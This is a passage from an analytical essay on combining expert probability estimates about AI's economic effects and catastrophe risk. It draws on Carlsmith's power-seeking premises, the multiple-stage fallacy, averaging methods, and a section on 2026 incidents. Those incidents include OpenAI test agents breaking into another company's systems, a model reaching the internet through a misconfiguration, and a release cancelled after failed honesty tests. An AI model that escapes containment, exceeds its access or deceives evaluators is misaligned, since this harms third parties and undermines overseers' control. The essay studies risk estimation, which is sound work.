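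| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth in 2045–2049 if rapid | Labour force participation in 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 4.0% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 23% | 6.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 5.5% | 50.0% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 3.4% | 55.8% |
| General public | 20% | 5.0% | 60.0% |

Computer scientists think rapid AI progress is less likely than economists do, but they expect it to have larger effects. Perhaps they imagine it more vividly or underestimate how long firms take to reorganise. The survey results are consistent with either explanation. Differences within each group are larger than those between the groups. For example, the middle half of the computer scientists' growth forecasts runs from 3.8% to 10%.

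In the main survey, the combined growth estimate depends much more on which field supplies the conditional forecasts than on which supplies the probabilities. The economists' own probabilities and conditional forecasts give average growth of 2.59% for 2045–2049. Taking the probabilities from the AI experts instead, so that the AI experts answer about AI and the economists about growth, changes this only to 2.61%. Keeping the economists' probabilities but using the AI experts' conditional forecasts gives 3.64%, about one percentage point more than the economists' own estimate.

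The median economist gave rapid progress a 10% chance in the main survey and 20% in the panel. The conditional growth forecasts differed much less, at 3.3% and 3.0% for 2025–2029 and 3.5% and 4.0% for 2045–2049. This is mildly encouraging, because a conditional estimate is useful to others only if it holds steady when opinions about the condition change, as the physiologist's estimate does when the chemist revises the particle count. But different people answered the two surveys, so the comparison doesn't show that any individual's estimates are stable.

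### A catastrophe inside a growth forecast

Some economists included AI catastrophe in their growth forecasts. One wrote that if progress were rapid, AI capabilities could advance faster than the means of controlling them, which might destroy most of civilisation and reduce growth to zero. This economist needed a view on alignment to answer a question about GDP. The forecast therefore contains a hidden average like those in the earlier sections, but with the fields reversed.

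Combining specialists' estimates can lead to double counting. Suppose an economist expects growth of 5% if alignment holds and 0% if it fails, and gives failure a 20% chance. Her expected growth is 4%. Someone who mistakes the 4% for growth without a catastrophe, and then applies an alignment researcher's 20% chance of failure to it, gets 3.2%.

The survey asked for medians, which a 20% chance of disaster would barely change, but a risk of that size should lower the 10th percentile noticeably. For 2045–2049, assuming rapid progress, the median economist put the 10th percentile of growth at 1.0%, and the median AI expert put it at 2.3%. Taken literally, these answers imply that the typical respondent in both groups gives at most a 10% chance to a catastrophe that leaves the economy stagnant or shrinking in those years. A quarter of the economists put their 10th percentile at zero or lower.

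This is weak evidence about their views on catastrophe. An economy that collapsed in 2035 could be growing fast by 2045 as it recovered. A respondent who took extinction seriously might also have ignored it when answering, because there would be no GDP to forecast.

### Six policies and a missing link

The respondents also forecast the effects of six policies:

- retraining grants of up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers
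- unemployment benefits of 75% of previous pay for up to 18 months
- a basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult
- federal spending of 0.4% of GDP a year to speed up AI development
- a tax of $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy users of electricity for AI
- a guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more

For each policy, the specialists estimated the effect on growth and on labour force participation, both unconditionally and supposing rapid progress. Karger and colleagues told them to ignore the conditions under which a government might adopt the policy. The policy questions are therefore about the effects of an intervention ("doing"), while the scenario questions in the same survey are about what to expect if a scenario is observed ("seeing").

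According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median economist expects retraining grants to raise labor force participation in 2030 by 0.5 percentage points unconditionally and by 1 point if AI progress is rapid. The expected increases in growth are 0.1 points unconditionally and 0.2 points under rapid progress. Better unemployment benefits are expected to affect neither outcome, and a basic income to lower participation without affecting growth. Economists expect a job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, but only 13.7% support it, compared with 71.8% for retraining, so they must care about more than these two outcomes.

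Many respondents added that rapid progress would make such policies more likely, and some thought it would make a basic income inevitable. Learning that a policy has passed can therefore change a forecast by more than the policy changes the outcome. Suppose that a basic income has no effect on growth, and that it passes in 60% of futures with rapid progress and 5% of the others. News that it had passed would raise the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 66%. Under the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029, expected growth would be 3.0% in futures with a basic income and 2.4% in those without.

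The 60% and the 5% are invented because the survey didn't ask for them. Its only question about whether each policy would pass covered the period to the end of 2026, and the economists' medians ranged from below 1% to 15%. That period is too early to show how politics would work in a world that reaches the rapid scenario in 2030. The survey thus has estimates of the probability of each level of capability, the economic outcome at each level, and the effect of each policy if imposed, but not the probability of each policy given the level of capability. Estimating that probability is a matter for political scientists, whom the survey did not recruit as a group, though its AI experts include policy researchers.

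### Conditions that never occur

The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to find out over time whose predictions are most accurate, but this will be difficult for the conditional forecasts. At most one of the three scenarios will be the best match in 2030, so the forecasts for the other two can't be tested. Based on the economists' own probabilities, there is an 86% chance that nobody will be able to score their forecasts about rapid progress.

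This also weakens the incentive to answer carefully. A $500 prize for the most accurate forecast under rapid progress would be worth $70 to someone who gave that scenario a 14% chance and was certain to win if it occurred, and the winner might have to wait until 2050 for the money. Karger and colleagues instead paid prizes for the best written explanations. This rewards thought, but a forecaster can write a persuasive explanation for a bad forecast.

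If rapid progress does occur, the forecasts can be compared with only one outcome, the growth of the American economy. The median economist gave an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2045–2049, and the median AI expert gave 2.3% to 9.3%. If both forecasts are roughly bell curves around their medians, growth of 5% would be about equally likely under either, so it would not show which was more accurate. Even growth of 8%, about twice the American average during the post-war boom of 1951–1973, would favour the AI expert by only about three to one.

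Researchers usually get around this by scoring forecasters on many questions about events in the next year. A good record on such questions shows skill at short-term forecasts under ordinary conditions, but it isn't obvious how much of that skill carries over to a world where machines outperform most workers. The superforecasters in the survey have excellent records. Their median forecast for growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress is 4.0%, which lies between the medians of the economists and the AI experts, but we can't tell from their records whether that forecast reflects good judgment or caution.

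Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to score. The Forecasting Research Institute earlier brought together 22 participants for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Those worried about AI gave an existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and the sceptics gave it 0.12%. Although the first estimate is more than 100 times the second, a century without a catastrophe would be only about 1.25 times as likely on the sceptics' view (0.9988/0.8). If both estimates had been conditional on a licensing law passing, and no such law ever passed, the century would provide no evidence about which group was right.

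## Multiplying and averaging estimates that are correlated

Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI estimates the probability of catastrophe by multiplying six conditional probabilities. His employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked reviewers for their own probabilities on the same six premises. Their answers show how much the combined estimate depends on whether one multiplies each reviewer's probabilities and then averages the results, or averages the probabilities for each premise and then multiplies.

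The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith gave these probabilities for the period up to 2070, each on the supposition that the earlier premises are true:

1. **Timelines:** building such systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
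3. **Alignment difficulty:** systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. **High-impact failures:** some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
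6. **Catastrophe:** the loss of power drastically reduces the value of humanity's future (95%).

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the premises. If only the disempowerment premise changed, it would have to rise from 40% to 78% for the product to reach 10%.

The six premises, like regulation, deployment pace and alignment failure, belong to different fields, and the last premise is partly an ethical question. By the chain rule, the product is exact if each number is a probability conditional on the earlier premises and all six come from one consistent set of beliefs. The product may be wrong if people don't assume the earlier premises are true when they answer, or if the numbers come from different people.

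### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the misuse of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is Nate Silver's forecast, which listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's list of errors. People multiply probabilities that don't assume the earlier stages happened, or they assume this but change their minds less than they would if they had watched those stages happen. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages.

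Conditioning properly on the earlier stages is hardest when one outside variable affects several of them. One reason Carlsmith doubted that high-impact failures would occur was that he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings. He also thought the world might still respond effectively after a trillion dollars of damage. Both judgments depend on how well institutions respond to accidents.

In a made-up example, institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. The probability of high-impact failures is 40% with competent institutions and 90% with incompetent ones, which averages to Carlsmith's 65%. The probability that those failures lead to disempowerment is 10% with competent institutions and 70% with incompetent ones, which averages to his 40%. But if high-impact failures have occurred, the chance that institutions are incompetent rises to 0.45/0.65, or 69%. The chance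 of disempowerment is then 0.69 × 70% + 0.31 × 10% = 52%. Someone who answers 40% has assumed the failures but not updated their view of the institutions. Using 52% would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.6%.

Neel Nanda, one of the reviewers, suggested treating warning accidents as a separate variable, which would make this link visible. Carlsmith said he had been thinking about raising his figure for disempowerment because disempowerment was more closely correlated with a trillion dollars of damage than his numbers reflected.

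In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI argues that the format explains much of the low total, because someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%. With n steps, the total is then about 1 in 2^n, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the results for six steps (1.6%) and three (12.5%).

Carlsmith anticipated the objection. His appendix reduces the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The shorter version is hardly an independent check, though, because he tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions.

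Soares also tried both formats. He roughly estimated 77% with three steps and 69% with six, so even someone alert to the fallacy got a lower answer from the longer chain. But the format changed his answer by only 8 percentage points, while his six-step total is 64 points above Carlsmith's. Most of their disagreement is therefore about AI and how well society would respond to it.

The result also depends on which outcome is broken into a chain of conditions. Soares suggests a chain for survival, in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who approach alignment seriously and competently. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put humanity's chance of survival at 22.5%. Soares doesn't hold these numbers himself, but uses them to show that moderate-looking answers can also make survival look unlikely.

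Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive even if any of the three is missing. For example, a research community that isn't very competent could solve an easy alignment problem. If the chance of survival were 50% whenever any of the three was missing, the overall chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or 61%.

His broader reply is that some events do require many things to happen. For example, it is not a fallacy to multiply probabilities when estimating the chance that a person wins the lottery and is struck by lightning soon after. An argument should have as many steps as there are separate uncertainties, and if one factor drives several premises, that factor should be a premise itself. This seems right, but it is hard to do, because whoever writes the premises has to know about links between fields before asking any specialist about them.

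Kaufman defends the method more generally in reply to Yudkowsky, who had criticised his estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman says that he did make each probability conditional, and that businesses successfully predict sales by estimating what share of customers will pass each step towards a purchase. But a business can measure each share among the customers who reached that step, which automatically makes its figures conditional, whereas nobody has such a record for AI catastrophe.

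Another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, worried that the premises make readers think about whether a particular AI system would escape control. But lasting safety requires that nobody deploys such a system. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If they all follow the same safety practice and so succeed or fail together, the chance is 10%. Lifland recommended also estimating the chance of reaching a stable, safe state. Carlsmith thought that a full account of a good future would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people misuse AI that works as intended.

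### Steps that can make up for one another

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used a longer chain in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. They estimate the probability that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They multiply ten conditional probabilities and get 0.4%. Much of the reduction comes from three of the ten: 60% for finding suitable algorithms, 40% for training them fast enough, and 16% for running them cheaply enough. These three multiply to 3.8%, and the other seven average about 72% each.

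One critic compared the method to calculating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above its average as 1/2^5, or about 3%, by assuming that each quantity has to be above its own average. For independent quantities with bell-curve distributions, the right answer is 50%, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Likewise, much better algorithms could make up for expensive computers. The critic later conceded that part of this was unfair, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had considered algorithms more efficient than the brain when they estimated costs.

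Sanders replied that their probabilities were conditional, and that some would have been far lower otherwise, because progress on AI would speed up the later steps. That answers the charge that they forgot to condition. It doesn't show that every step is necessary. If AI can reach the goal without a certain step, then

P(goal) = P(goal and step) + P(goal and no step)

and a chain that includes the step leaves out the second term, however careful the conditioning.

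Carlsmith's chain has less of this problem. He argues that almost any takeover by power-seeking AI would involve a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity, so the premises requiring those outcomes exclude few routes. He admits that people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy them by accident, so he calls his estimate a lower bound and would add perhaps one or two percentage points.

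The dispute continued in reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog gave a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent AI, 30% that ordinary training fails to align it, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that humans don't shut it down after a near miss, and 80% that the AI can then defeat them. The product is 2.6%. He said he knew about the fallacy and had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages.

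Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, thinks the blogger committed it anyway. Ordinary training and better methods could both fail because alignment is hard, so if one fails, the other is more likely to fail too. If the chance that better methods fail were 70% instead of 30%, the blogger's total would rise to 6%. Harms also objects to the blogger's use of an "outside view", a general presumption of uncertainty, at each step. By the same reasoning, someone could give humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years and arrive at a 63% chance of extinction.

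### Ten people and four totals

Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a single number for each premise, so with his own there are ten sets of answers. The table shows four ways of combining them. The totals were calculated for this report from the public answers, and neither Carlsmith nor the reviewers published them.

| Method | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Multiply each person's six numbers, then take the mean | 10.6% |
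| Take the mean for each premise, then multiply | 5.6% |
| Take the median for each premise, then multiply | 8.9% |
| Multiply each person's six numbers, then take the median | 4.3% |

The decimals are only for comparison. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy told reviewers that it wanted a loose sense of their views on imprecise claims.

The two results based on means differ because people who give a high probability to one premise tend to give high probabilities to others. For two premises with probabilities X and Y, the average over the group obeys

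mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive if people who give a high X also tend to give a high Y. For alignment difficulty and disempowerment, the correlation across the ten people is 0.91. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, gave them 75% and 95%, while the philosopher David Thorstad gave them 0.1% and 0.5%. The mean of the ten products for this pair is 33%, but the product of the two means is 27%.

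Averaging each premise separately also conditions too little. Suppose an assembler considers each of the ten people equally likely to have the right probabilities. If the first four premises came true, she should give more weight to those who had expected this. Kokotajlo's weight would rise from 10% to 29% and Lifland's to 25%, while Thorstad's would fall almost to zero. Her probability of disempowerment would then be 71%, compared with the simple mean of 52%. The last column below shows the results of reweighting the ten people this way at every step.

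| Premise | Carlsmith | Simple mean | Median | Reweighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 62% | 65% | 62% |
| Incentives | 80% | 69% | 80% | 66% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 51% | 57.5% | 59% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 58% | 64% | 66% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 52% | 50% | 71% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 92.5% | 94% |
| Product | 5.1% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 10.6% |

Multiplying the reweighted means gives the same 10.6% as averaging the ten individual products. Kokotajlo and Lifland contribute 7.4 of those 10.6 percentage points, so the figure doesn't represent the group's view. The median of the products, 4.3%, is much less sensitive to their estimates.

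The product of the medians is about twice the median of the products because most people strongly doubt at least one premise, but which one differs from person to person. An anonymous reviewer gave 90% to timelines, 80% to alignment difficulty and 90% to disempowerment, but only 10% to high-impact failures, for an overall estimate of 2.3%. Taking the median for each premise removes that reviewer's main reason for optimism, along with other people's.

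The product of a person's estimates may not match their estimate of the overall risk. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65% and mentioned worries about the multiple-stage fallacy. Requiring six numbers also excludes Soares, who originally answered in a different format. Including his later rough numbers raises the mean of the products from 10.6% to 15.9%, and the product of the means from 5.6% to 7.4%.

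### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy also paid for a larger exercise by Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters. The participants answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and gave their final forecasts in May 2023. Their median probabilities for the six premises, in order, were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to about 0.2%, but the group's overall forecast for the same catastrophe was 1%.

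Someone who had only the superforecasters' six medians to multiply would report a risk one fifth as large as the group's own answer. This gap doesn't prove that any superforecaster was inconsistent, because the product of medians can differ from the median of products, as it does among the reviewers.

The wording of the question mattered as well. The superforecasters gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 from AI that escapes human control, supposing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, and a 40% chance that AGI arrives by then. Multiplying the two gives a 2.4% risk by 2200 from AGI that arrives by 2070. The later deadline could explain part of the gap between 2.4% and 1%, and so could the fact that the question doesn't require the six premises to be true.

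The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did (their estimates multiply to 42%, his to 21%) and the last three much less likely (0.5%, against his 25%). Combining their estimates for the first three with his for the last three gives 10%, and the reverse gives 0.1%. Both results are outside the range between the superforecasters' overall estimate of 0.2% and Carlsmith's 5%.

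Mixing estimates from different forecasters is risky because a forecaster's answer to one premise may depend on how they answered the one before. Someone who interprets "much harder" loosely will give alignment difficulty a higher probability, but will give high-impact failures a lower probability if that premise is true. For the two premises together, the superforecasters' answers give 14.5% and Carlsmith's give 26%. Combining the superforecasters' 58% for alignment difficulty with Carlsmith's 65% for high-impact failures gives 38%, which is higher than both.

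Choosing whom to trust for each premise can still be reasonable if everyone interprets the premises the same way. Carlsmith considers the last premise substantially a matter of ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of the superforecasters' medians from 0.2% to 0.5%. The other changes above had much larger effects because they involved premises on which knowledge of AI is hard to separate from knowledge of politics.

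### How averaging creates a link that nobody believes in

Averaging can make two subquestions look linked even when every specialist thinks they are independent. Carlsmith told Soares that the difficulty of alignment and the quality of society's response seem largely uncorrelated in reality. Suppose two specialists, a pessimist and an optimist, agree with Carlsmith about this. The pessimist gives a 90% chance that alignment is hard and a 90% chance that the response is poor. The optimist gives each a 10% chance.

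| | Alignment is hard | Response is poor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Optimist | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 41% |

If the two subquestions were independent in the averaged distribution, the chance of both would be 50% × 50%, or 25%, but it is 41%. In that distribution, learning that alignment is hard raises the chance of a poor response from 50% to 82%, although both specialists say it should make no difference.

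In general, if two specialists give A the probabilities a₁ and a₂, give B the probabilities b₁ and b₂, and consider A and B independent, an equal average of their joint distributions has a covariance of

(a₁ − a₂) × (b₁ − b₂) / 4

In this example, the two equally weighted specialists differ by 0.8 on A and by 0.8 on B, so averaging their products gives 41%, while multiplying their averages gives 25%. The gap is 0.8 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.16. Even if each specialist treats A and B as independent, the two remain independent in the combined estimate only if the specialists agree about A or agree about B. Unequal weights don't change this unless one specialist gets no weight.

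The 41% is correct for someone who thinks that one of the two specialists is right about everything but doesn't know which. For that person, learning that alignment is hard is evidence that the pessimist is right, and so also that the response will be poor. But if the specialists' accuracy about engineering is unrelated to their accuracy about politics, the assembler should average the estimates for each subquestion and then multiply the averages, which gives 25%.

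The same choice separates the reviewers' 10.6% from their 5.6%. Averaging the individual products assumes that a reviewer who is right about one premise is likely to be right about the rest, while averaging the estimates for each premise before multiplying assumes that accuracy on one premise is no guide to accuracy on another. Carlsmith suspected that the premises were linked mainly in the first way, because several of them would be more likely if Yudkowsky were right about AI in general. But the studies of skill transfer that Ballantyne describes give little reason to think that a good judge of training methods is also a good judge of governments. The truth probably lies between these two assumptions, but we can't tell where from the reviewers' numbers alone.

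Geometric averaging avoids the false link in this example. The assembler multiplies the two specialists' probabilities for each of the four combinations of answers, takes the square root of each product, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Every combination then gets 25%, so the two subquestions remain independent.

A plain geometric mean of the reviewers' chains, without rescaling, also gives the same result, 1.4%, whether someone multiplies or averages first. The disadvantage is that a single very low estimate has a large effect. Thorstad's six numbers multiply to about 0.00002%, and leaving him out raises the result from 1.4% to 4.7%.

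### What separate probabilities can establish

Specialists who don't want to give conditional estimates could instead give only a marginal probability for their own subquestion. Whoever combines the estimates would then have to guess how the subquestions are linked. Some current AI risk models assume that their parts are independent, but without that assumption, the same marginal probabilities allow a wide range of overall probabilities.

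Suppose three specialists each estimate the probability of a different event, giving 65%, 80% and 40%. These are Carlsmith's first three numbers, treated here as marginal probabilities for illustration. If the events are independent, the probability that all three occur is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 20.8%.

The probability that all three events happen could be as high as 40%, if the third happens only in futures where the other two also happen. It can't be higher, because all three can't happen together more often than the least likely one happens. It could also be zero. The first event doesn't happen in 35% of futures, and the second doesn't happen in 20%. If those futures don't overlap, at least one of the two is missing from 55% of all futures, and the 40% in which the third event happens could fall entirely within that 55%.

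For any three events, the limits are

max(0, P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − 2) ≤ P(A and B and C) ≤ the smallest of P(A), P(B) and P(C)

Better estimates of the marginals would not remove this uncertainty. Even if the three specialists were exactly right about 65%, 80% and 40%, the probability of all three events could be anywhere from zero to 40%.

A single conditional estimate narrows the range considerably. If the first two events have probabilities of 65% and 80%, the probability that both occur must be between 45% and 65%. If a specialist also gives the third event a 50% chance when the first two occur, the probability of all three must be between 22.5% and 32.5%. This range excludes the 20.8% obtained by assuming independence, even though the specialist has said nothing about how the first two events are linked.

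## Feedback between alignment, deployment and regulation

The chain rule has to start from an unconditional estimate, and it is hard to say which specialist could supply one for regulation, deployment or alignment. The economist can't forecast the pace of deployment until she knows whether strict regulation will pass. The political scientist says that regulation depends on whether AI systems visibly misbehave, and the machine-learning researcher says that misbehaviour depends on how fast companies deploy.

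In an extreme version, each specialist is certain of one rule:

- Misbehaviour is visible exactly when deployment is fast.
- Regulation passes exactly when misbehaviour is visible.
- Deployment is fast exactly when there is no regulation.

Any two of these rules are consistent, but all three can't hold at once. If deployment is fast, misbehaviour is visible, so regulation passes and deployment is slow. If deployment is slow, there is no visible misbehaviour and no regulation, so deployment is fast.

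The specialists could easily miss the contradiction. If each of them gives a 50% chance to both variables in their own rule, any two specialists will agree about the one variable they share. *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory* (2024) gives the puzzle in its simplest form, with three yes-or-no quantities that each have a 50% chance of "yes" and are required to always differ from one another. Any two can differ, but the third then has to match one of them.

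Less certain specialists can have the same problem. At least one of the three rules fails in every future, so their chances of failing must add up to at least 100%. If each rule holds in 80% of futures, the chances of failing add up to only 60%, so no joint distribution fits the estimates. With 50% chances throughout, three equally reliable rules are compatible only if each holds in at most two thirds of futures.

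### When overlapping estimates are sure to fit

The mathematician Vorob'ev worked out when this kind of conflict can arise. According to *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021), which deals with a similar problem in quantum physics, he stated his theorem in 1959 and proved it in 1962. Suppose several specialists each give probabilities for a group of variables, and their figures agree wherever the groups overlap. At least one joint distribution always fits all the figures if the overlaps form no loop, but there may not be one if they do.

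*On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) describes a test for loops. The test repeatedly crosses out any variable that appears in only one group and drops any group that lies wholly inside another. If everything disappears, there is no loop. The machine-learning researcher's group is pace and misbehaviour, and the political scientist's is misbehaviour and regulation. Pace and regulation each appear once, so they are crossed out. That leaves two identical groups containing only misbehaviour, so one is dropped and misbehaviour can then be crossed out too. But if the economist adds a group of regulation and pace, every variable appears in two groups and no group lies inside another, so nothing can be removed and there is a loop.

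Without the economist, the assembler can build a joint distribution by gluing the two groups together at misbehaviour:

P(pace, misbehaviour, regulation) = P(pace, misbehaviour) × P(misbehaviour, regulation) / P(misbehaviour)

Suppose fast deployment and visible misbehaviour occur together in 40% of futures, misbehaviour and regulation occur together in 35%, and misbehaviour occurs in 50% overall. The formula gives a probability of 0.4 × 0.35 / 0.5 = 28% that all three occur together. It assumes that pace and regulation are independent given misbehaviour, meaning that legislators react to incidents but not to the pace itself. The theorem shows that the figures are consistent with each other, but not that this assumption is true.

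A loop doesn't always produce a contradiction. If the three rules each held in 60% of futures, for example, the figures would be consistent. But someone has to check all three together, because agreement between each pair of specialists doesn't guarantee consistency. Having one specialist estimate all three variables together would remove the loop, but that specialist would need expertise in all three fields.

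Conditional estimates can conflict even when there are only two variables. The machine-learning researcher gives visible misbehaviour an 80% chance if deployment is fast and 20% if it is slow. The odds of misbehaviour are therefore 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, a ratio of 16. In any joint distribution of two yes-or-no variables, this ratio is the same whichever variable one conditions on. Suppose the economist gives fast deployment a 48% chance if misbehaviour is visible and 84% if it isn't. Her odds of fast deployment are about 0.92 and 5.25, a ratio of 0.18 rather than 16, so no joint distribution fits both sets of estimates.

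In 1989, Arnold and Press gave general conditions for conditional estimates to be compatible, and *On compatibility/incompatibility of two discrete probability distributions* (2019) adds a test that uses the rank of a matrix. Under mild assumptions, compatible conditionals determine the whole joint distribution. If the economist had answered 80% and 20%, like the researcher, the assembler could have deduced that fast deployment has a 50% chance, without anybody having to answer first.

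The researcher and the economist can both be right, despite the conflict between the 16 and the 0.18, because they are talking about deployment at different times. The researcher means that fast deployment leads to misbehaviour, while the economist means that misbehaviour leads to slower deployment afterwards.

### Putting dates on the variables

Giving each variable a date removes the circularity, because one year's outcomes then affect deployment in the next year. Under the three extreme rules, fast and slow years alternate. Fast deployment in one year causes misbehaviour and regulation that year, which slow deployment the next year. The slow year has no misbehaviour, so regulation lapses and deployment speeds up again.

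With more moderate estimates, the chances settle towards stable values. Suppose that in any year visible misbehaviour has an 80% chance under fast deployment and a 20% chance under slow deployment. Regulation has a 70% chance after misbehaviour and a 10% chance otherwise. Fast deployment in the following year has a 30% chance with regulation and a 90% chance without it. These figures give the economist's 48% (0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 90%) and 84% (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 90%). Starting from a year of fast deployment, the chances develop as follows.

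| Year | Fast deployment | Visible misbehaviour | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 58% |
| 2 | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 65% | 59% | 45% |
| 4 | 63% | 58% | 45% |

If f is the chance of fast deployment in one year, the chance of misbehaviour is 0.2 + 0.6f, and the chance of regulation is 0.22 + 0.36f. The chance of fast deployment in the next year is then 0.768 − 0.216f. This equals f when f is 0.768/1.216, or about 63%, and the chance of fast deployment approaches that figure over the years from any starting point.

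An economist who assumed that there would be no regulation would put fast deployment at 90%. Her mistake would then spread to colleagues who relied on her forecast. The researcher would put misbehaviour at 74% instead of 58%, and the political scientist would put regulation at 54% instead of 45%. Regulation would then be judged more likely than not, based on a forecast that assumed there would be none.

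The calculation depends on the dates. If the same six numbers described a single moment, the three rules would fail in about 20%, 22% and 19% of futures. These add up to 61%, short of the necessary 100%, so no joint distribution would fit the six numbers.

Once the variables are dated, six numbers are enough only if they never change. If they could differ from one quarter to the next, ten years would require 240. The calculation also depends on assumptions about timing that aren't among the six numbers. In the example, regulation lapses unless legislators renew it each year. If laws stayed in force instead, regulation would eventually pass in almost every future, and fast deployment would settle at 30% instead of 63%.

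The speed of the response matters too, and nobody has measured it for AI. If no law is in force or on its way at the start, the example gives an expected 2.7 years of fast deployment in the first four. If a law took four years to affect deployment, the figure would be 3.6 years, and the economist's 90% would be right for the whole period. So whether she can ignore politics depends on how far ahead she is forecasting and how quickly legislators act.

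### Incidents, pauses and laws in late 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The events of the following months provide a rough check on each link in the loop, although one sequence of events can't establish probabilities.

Unlike in the example, misbehaviour became visible before deployment. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the July incident began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. In September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. An assembler who asked only about the pace of releases would therefore have asked about the wrong variable.

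Slowing down didn't make problems less visible either. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the September incident and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities. How much misbehaviour people see depends partly on how hard they look, as in the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel.

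Misbehaviour slowed development even though no law required it. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some uses of its models in research and reported "great cost and delays" from the stricter security that followed. During an 11-day pause in September, it also stopped some training of models intended for release, although it said that other research continued. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company then called off a release because the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the new safety requirements slow releases.

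These delays were short. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier one, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Bloomberg also describes a heated contest with Anthropic, which was days away from its stock market debut. Someone who classified whole years as fast or slow would probably still call 2026 fast.

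The example has no direct link from misbehaviour to the pace of deployment. With such a link, a similar pace could have a different cause. Suppose companies voluntarily hold back after visible misbehaviour, so that without regulation the chance of fast deployment is 60% after such misbehaviour and 90% otherwise. Suppose also that legislators regulate in 10% of years, regardless of misbehaviour. The chance of fast deployment then settles near 68%, close to the original 63%. An assembler who looked only at the pace could hardly tell whether companies or legislators were responding to misbehaviour. But if competition led companies to stop holding back, the 68% would rise to 84%, while the 63%, which depends on legislators, would not change.

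### What governments did and declined to do

Misbehaviour by AI systems led to many proposals for regulation but little binding law. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a bill of their own. The House bill was still in committee at the end of November.

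The House bill also shows that a law can fail to cover the event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. The July incident seems to meet neither condition. A political scientist could correctly forecast that the bill will pass because of such incidents, and an alignment researcher could still wrongly assume that it covers those incidents.

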